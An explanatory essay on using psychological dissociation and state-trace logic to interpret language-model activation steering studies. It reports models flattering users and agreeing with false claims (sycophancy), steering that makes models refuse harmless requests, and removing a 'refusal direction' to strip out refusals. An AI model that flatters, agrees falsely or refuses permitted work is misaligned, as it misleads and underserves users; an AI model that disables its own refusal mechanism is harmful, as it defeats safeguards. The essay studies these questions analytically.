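Minder and colleagues had to look at what the models did to decide which latents mattered. Psychologists usually have little except people's behaviour to go on, and they have long used dissociations to divide it into components. A dissociation is a result in which a manipulation changes one measure of behaviour and leaves another unchanged. The manipulation can be an instruction, a drug or, in studies of patients, a brain injury. Psychologists reason that if one component produced both behaviours, changing it should change both. Researchers now apply this reasoning to language models, whose activations they can manipulate directly.

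### Single dissociations

Suppose a patient fails a memory test after a brain injury but still passes a naming test. This is a single dissociation, and it may only show that the memory test is harder. If both tests depend on one general capacity, and the injury cuts it from 100 units to 60, the patient will pass a naming test that needs 50 units and fail a memory test that needs 80.

A measure can also stay the same because it is already at its limit. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a language model refused 68% of harmful requests and 0% of harmless ones. Removing one direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests to 20%. Its refusals of harmless requests stayed at 0%, but they could not have fallen whatever the direction does.

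A single dissociation is more useful as evidence against a specific theory that rules it out. The cognitive scientist Chater gives the example of phonological dyslexia, in which people can read most real words but have trouble with invented ones. Some neural network models of reading have difficulty reproducing this pattern.

### Double dissociations

In a double dissociation, each of two manipulations affects a different measure. For example, one patient might fail a memory test and pass a naming test, while a second patient does the reverse. Difficulty can't explain both results, because anyone with too little capacity for the easier test should also fail the harder one. Luck and Lipp told participants that the shocks were over, which detectably changed only the late skin response, so their instruction produced at most half of a double dissociation.

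Double dissociations are stronger evidence, but Dunn and Kirsner (1988) point out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce them too. This can happen when the process helps one task and hinders the other. Suppose passing a speed test requires caution below 7 and passing a proofreading test requires caution above 3. Healthy people, at 5, pass both. People whose caution rises to 9 after an injury fail only the speed test, while those whose caution falls to 1 fail only the proofreading test.

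The same thing can happen when both behaviours increase with the variable, if one starts at its maximum and the other at its minimum.

| Value of the variable | Behaviour A (needs more than 3) | Behaviour B (needs more than 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no manipulation) | present | absent |
| 9 | present | present |
| 1 | absent | absent |

Raising the variable changes only B, and lowering it changes only A. One variable with two thresholds has produced a double dissociation.

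Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher randomly damages such a network 1,000 times, and the difference between its scores on two tasks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 of the damaged networks will score more than 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. Someone who reported one striking case of each kind would seem to have found two components. The risk is serious in research on patients, because researchers often publish the unusual cases.

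### Plaut's damaged reading network

Some people with acquired reading disorders read abstract words less well than concrete ones, and at least one patient showed the reverse. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined how the same pattern could arise in a network without such modules.

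The network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* describes its two sets of connections. Feed-forward connections carried activity from the spelling towards the meaning. Recurrent connections passed activity from the meaning units through a group of "clean-up" units and back again, which moved a rough first version of the meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. The network used both sets for all words, but concrete words had more semantic features, so for them it made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

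Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. For example, suppose a concrete word gets 40 points of support from the feed-forward connections and 60 from the recurrent connections, while an abstract word gets 70 and 30.

| Damage | Concrete word | Abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Feed-forward support halved | 80 | 65 |
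| Clean-up support halved | 70 | 85 |

This was only the typical result. The damage was random, and damaging either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit, so a researcher could not even tell from one patient of each kind which connections were injured.

Plaut's result refutes the claim that a double dissociation between two kinds of word requires a module for each kind. A researcher could still have correctly inferred from the dissociation that the network had two parts with different functions, and that the two kinds of word relied on them to different degrees. The simulation shows a possible cause of the patients' deficits, but doesn't establish that it was the actual cause.

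Chater's *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes what happens when a researcher systematically damages a simple electrical system. The paper argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal what a system's modules are, even when it does consist of modules. Chater concludes that double dissociation is unreliable as a general principle and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence.

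### State-trace analysis

A dissociation requires one effect to be absent, which is hard to establish. State-trace analysis avoids this requirement by asking how two measures change together. The researcher draws a graph with one measure on each axis and plots every condition as a point. If a single variable x determines both measures, then

A = f(x), B = g(x)

The method assumes that f and g are monotone, meaning that each only rises or only falls as x increases. They can be curved, and one can be much flatter than the other. All the points must then lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. If they don't, at least two variables are involved.

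Here are two invented experiments with the conditions in order of measure A.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 10, 30, 60, 80 | 5, 6, 20, 70 |
| Experiment 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 20, 70, 50 |

One variable is enough to explain experiment 1, because B never falls as A rises. This is true even though the step from the first condition to the second looks like a dissociation, with A rising by 20 and B by only 1. In experiment 2, B rises from 20 to 70 and then falls to 50, and no monotone curve passes through all three points. Dunn and Kirsner call this a reversed association, because the measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others.

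An ordinary double dissociation may not pass this test. Suppose healthy people score 90 on both measure A and measure B, one patient scores 40 on A and 90 on B, and another scores the reverse. These points lie on a curve that is flat and then falls, as in the example about caution. Scores of 50 on both measures from a third patient would rule out a single variable.

The method has several weaknesses:

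- Two processes that always change together produce a single curve, so a single curve doesn't prove that there is only one process.
- A broken curve reveals a second variable but not what it is. Plaut's network could produce one without having a module for either kind of word.
- Measurements contain errors, so a break has to be larger than chance would produce. If the conditions are far apart on both measures, a monotone curve may fit them however many variables there are.
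- Averages can break the curve even when each person's results fit one. Suppose one treatment moves only the first person, from (0, 0) to (10, 0), another moves only the second person, from (0, 0) to (0, 10), and a third moves both to (10, 10). Each person's points lie on a rising curve. The averages are (0, 0), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (10, 10), which do not.

### Sycophantic agreement and praise

Sycophancy in a language model is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, divided it into sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, such as calling a professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is. They compared both with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a user's true claim. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those the model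 answered reliably when the user gave no opinion, so that its errors would not come from ignorance.

For each behaviour, the direction w is the average of the activations at the end of responses that showed it minus the average for responses that did not. The model was then steered by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it ran. A positive multiple should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change in the target behaviour over all layers, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

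| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 / 1.02 | 10.40 / 1.51 | 7.09 / 0.55 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.67 / 0.40 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 7.55 / 2.20 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.34 / 0.42 | 3.86 / 0.00 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

Sycophantic agreement and praise show a double dissociation. Adding the agreement direction produces more agreement and less praise than adding the praise direction does. A general tendency to please the user, which raised both behaviours, could not explain this. A single variable could fit the results only if it had agreement at one end and praise at the other, which would be an odd form of sycophancy. Adding both directions at once would test that possibility, since such a variable could not increase both behaviours.

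The evidence has two gaps. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't report steering with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of each effect any disturbance of that size might cause. They also measured praise in a separate test, in which the model completed the phrase "you are" and a classifier rated the adjective, so we know less about whether agreement and praise are independent within one ordinary answer.

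### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

The claim that sycophantic agreement is separate from genuine agreement is harder to defend. In the main experiment, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Sycophantic agreement could only rise and genuine agreement could only fall, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added the direction for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. A single variable, such as a general readiness to agree, would give the same results if the threshold for agreeing were lower for claims the model recognises as true.

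The directions alone don't show whether the behaviours have separate internal components. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were nearly identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). But two perpendicular directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both increase a variable that lies along the diagonal (1, 1). Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that steering was still selective after they removed the other behaviours' directions from the one they were steering with. This step need not remove an effect on a shared variable. In the example, removing (0, 1) from (1, 0) leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and adding it would still increase the diagonal variable.

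Their experiment on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a better test because neither rate started at its limit. The rows are in order of agreement with false claims, so the table can be read as a state trace.

| Intervention on Qwen3-30B | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic direction subtracted | 45.3% | 6.0% |
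| Genuine direction subtracted | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Genuine direction added | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Sycophantic direction added | 52.7% | 6.3% |

The last column falls from 9.1% to 6.3% between the last two rows. It should never fall if one readiness to agree determined both rates, so the drop suggests a second variable. However, the order of those rows depends on the difference between 50.7% and 52.7%, which could be chance. Its standard error is about 1.4 points if these are shares of all 2,451 answers and the runs were independent. Every run used the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question would be more precise, but Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report this.

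They also tested longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while adding the genuine direction made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one. The two kinds of agreement therefore look separate in how early the model gives in, but much less so in how often it changes its position.

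### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divided sycophantic agreement differently in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They looked for a double dissociation between giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for the two behaviours were similar (cosine 0.84), and each direction changed both behaviours about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the directions had different effects.

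| Direction used on Llama-3.1-8B | Range of factual sycophancy | Range of opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 points | 19 points |
| Opinion | 11 points | 59 points |

Each direction also changed the other behaviour, so this is not a double dissociation. The factual direction changed the two behaviours almost equally. Yet it affected factual sycophancy more than the opinion direction did, and opinion sycophancy less. This pattern would be hard to produce if both measures increased with a single variable. The comparison is rough, since the opinion direction's effect on factual sycophancy was irregular, and Baez and colleagues warn that the two sets of conversations may differ in irrelevant ways.

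They also found that using two directions with separately chosen strengths reduced sycophancy further than one combined direction, from 14% to 7% for opinions and from 11% to 9% for facts. This is weaker evidence for two components than it seems, because two adjustable strengths allow more settings, and the best of them will usually beat the best setting of a single direction.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

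Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stops the refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's judgement of harm has a separate direction, though many researchers had assumed that the refusal direction represented harmfulness.

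Zhao and colleagues studied Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. In these models, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the reply. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They computed a refusal direction at the last of the fixed tokens, as the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. In Llama2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1.

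Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. To separate refusal from judgement, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

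Adding the harmfulness direction made the models begin to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, while they generally still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" for harmful requests, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with other wordings of the question. They also computed directions at neighbouring tokens, and the direction from the last token of the request changed the judgement most in Qwen2 and Llama3.

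This is a single dissociation, because the refusal direction changes refusals with little effect on the model's judgement of the request, but the harmfulness direction changes both. Separate components could still produce this pattern if the model first judges the request and then uses that judgement to decide whether to refuse. Changing the first step would then affect both behaviours, while changing the second would affect only refusal, so we would not expect a double dissociation.

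One variable with two thresholds could also produce a single dissociation, but it has trouble with the full set of results:

| Condition | Judged harmful? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | no | no |
| Harmless request, refusal direction added | mostly no | yes |
| Harmful request | yes | yes |
| Harmful request, refusal direction subtracted | yes | mostly no |

Refusal would need the lower threshold to explain the second row and the higher threshold to explain the last row. Taken at face value, this reversed association rules out a single variable.

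All the wordings that Zhao and colleagues report used "Certainly" for harmful and "No" for harmless, but "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. A model that still answers "No" when the refusal direction is added could therefore have changed its judgement of the request. Suppose the direction makes a harmless request seem more harmful, which pushes the answer towards "Certainly" by 2 units, but also favours negative words in general, which pushes it towards "No" by 3. The answer stays "No" although the judgement has changed. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to make the models answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, which is some sign of such a bias towards particular words. Reversing the two words, or using neutral labels such as A and B, would be a better test.

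Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had little effect otherwise. They don't report a comparison with random directions.

The study's evidence from unsteered models avoids the problem with "No". Some models refused harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", but their activations at the end of these requests were closer to those for harmless requests. When the models accepted harmful requests, the activations at that point were closer to those for harmful requests. At the last fixed token, both patterns reversed. A single variable could explain one of these mismatches between judgement and refusal, but not both. The objection about averaging still applies because the results are averages over different requests, but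 this is the best evidence in the study for two components.

### Later tests of harmfulness and refusal

Several studies from 2026 support the separation, mostly by comparing directions. *HARC* (2026) reports the same general structure in five model families and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the activation change that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. As with the two kinds of agreement, perpendicular directions alone do not show that the two have separate effects on behaviour.

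Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but in a stricter test against random directions of the same length it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". The original experiments lacked this control. Zhao and colleagues used older Llama models, so the failure doesn't overturn their result, but it makes the result less certain for Llama models.

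Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction and tested moral judgement, which is broader than judging whether a request is harmful. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero and the judgement scores barely changed (0.73 and 0.75). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction lowered moral judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it at about 0.747. Refusal and moral judgement therefore dissociated in OLMo but not in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal in Llama draws on a wide range of moral information, and in OLMo mainly on a narrow signal of harm. Patching experiments on 42 pairs of requests are consistent with this for OLMo, although the confidence interval for the direct comparison between refusal and judgement included zero.

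### One refusal direction or many?

Refusal may have several components. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different reasons for declining a request, including danger, missing information and questions that treat the model as human. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6.

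Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. In Gemma-2-9B, each raised refusals to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless requests. Most differences between directions would be hard to see at rates this high, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. They found the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though some directions took effect more gradually. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to mention safety or the law, and others led it to say that it was not human or did not understand.

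Removing directions gave different results. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a single direction stopped between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals on a mixed set of harmful requests that the models normally refused, depending on the direction and the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped between 69.5% and 87.1%.

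Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a core and also have parts of their own. One common component could account for much of this. Suppose each of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.7 with a common direction c, and the remaining parts of the directions are orthogonal to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is typical of the measured values. Adding any one of them increases the activation along c, so each causes refusal if added strongly enough. Removing one leaves 1 − 0.49 = 51% of the signal along c, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. The average of all 11 has a cosine of about 0.96 with c, so removing it leaves only about 9%.

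Eleven directions are compatible with a single component that controls whether the model refuses. The different styles of refusal are better evidence for further components, because a variable that only made refusal more or less likely would not determine which reason the model gives. A measure that records only whether the model refused can't detect these differences in style.
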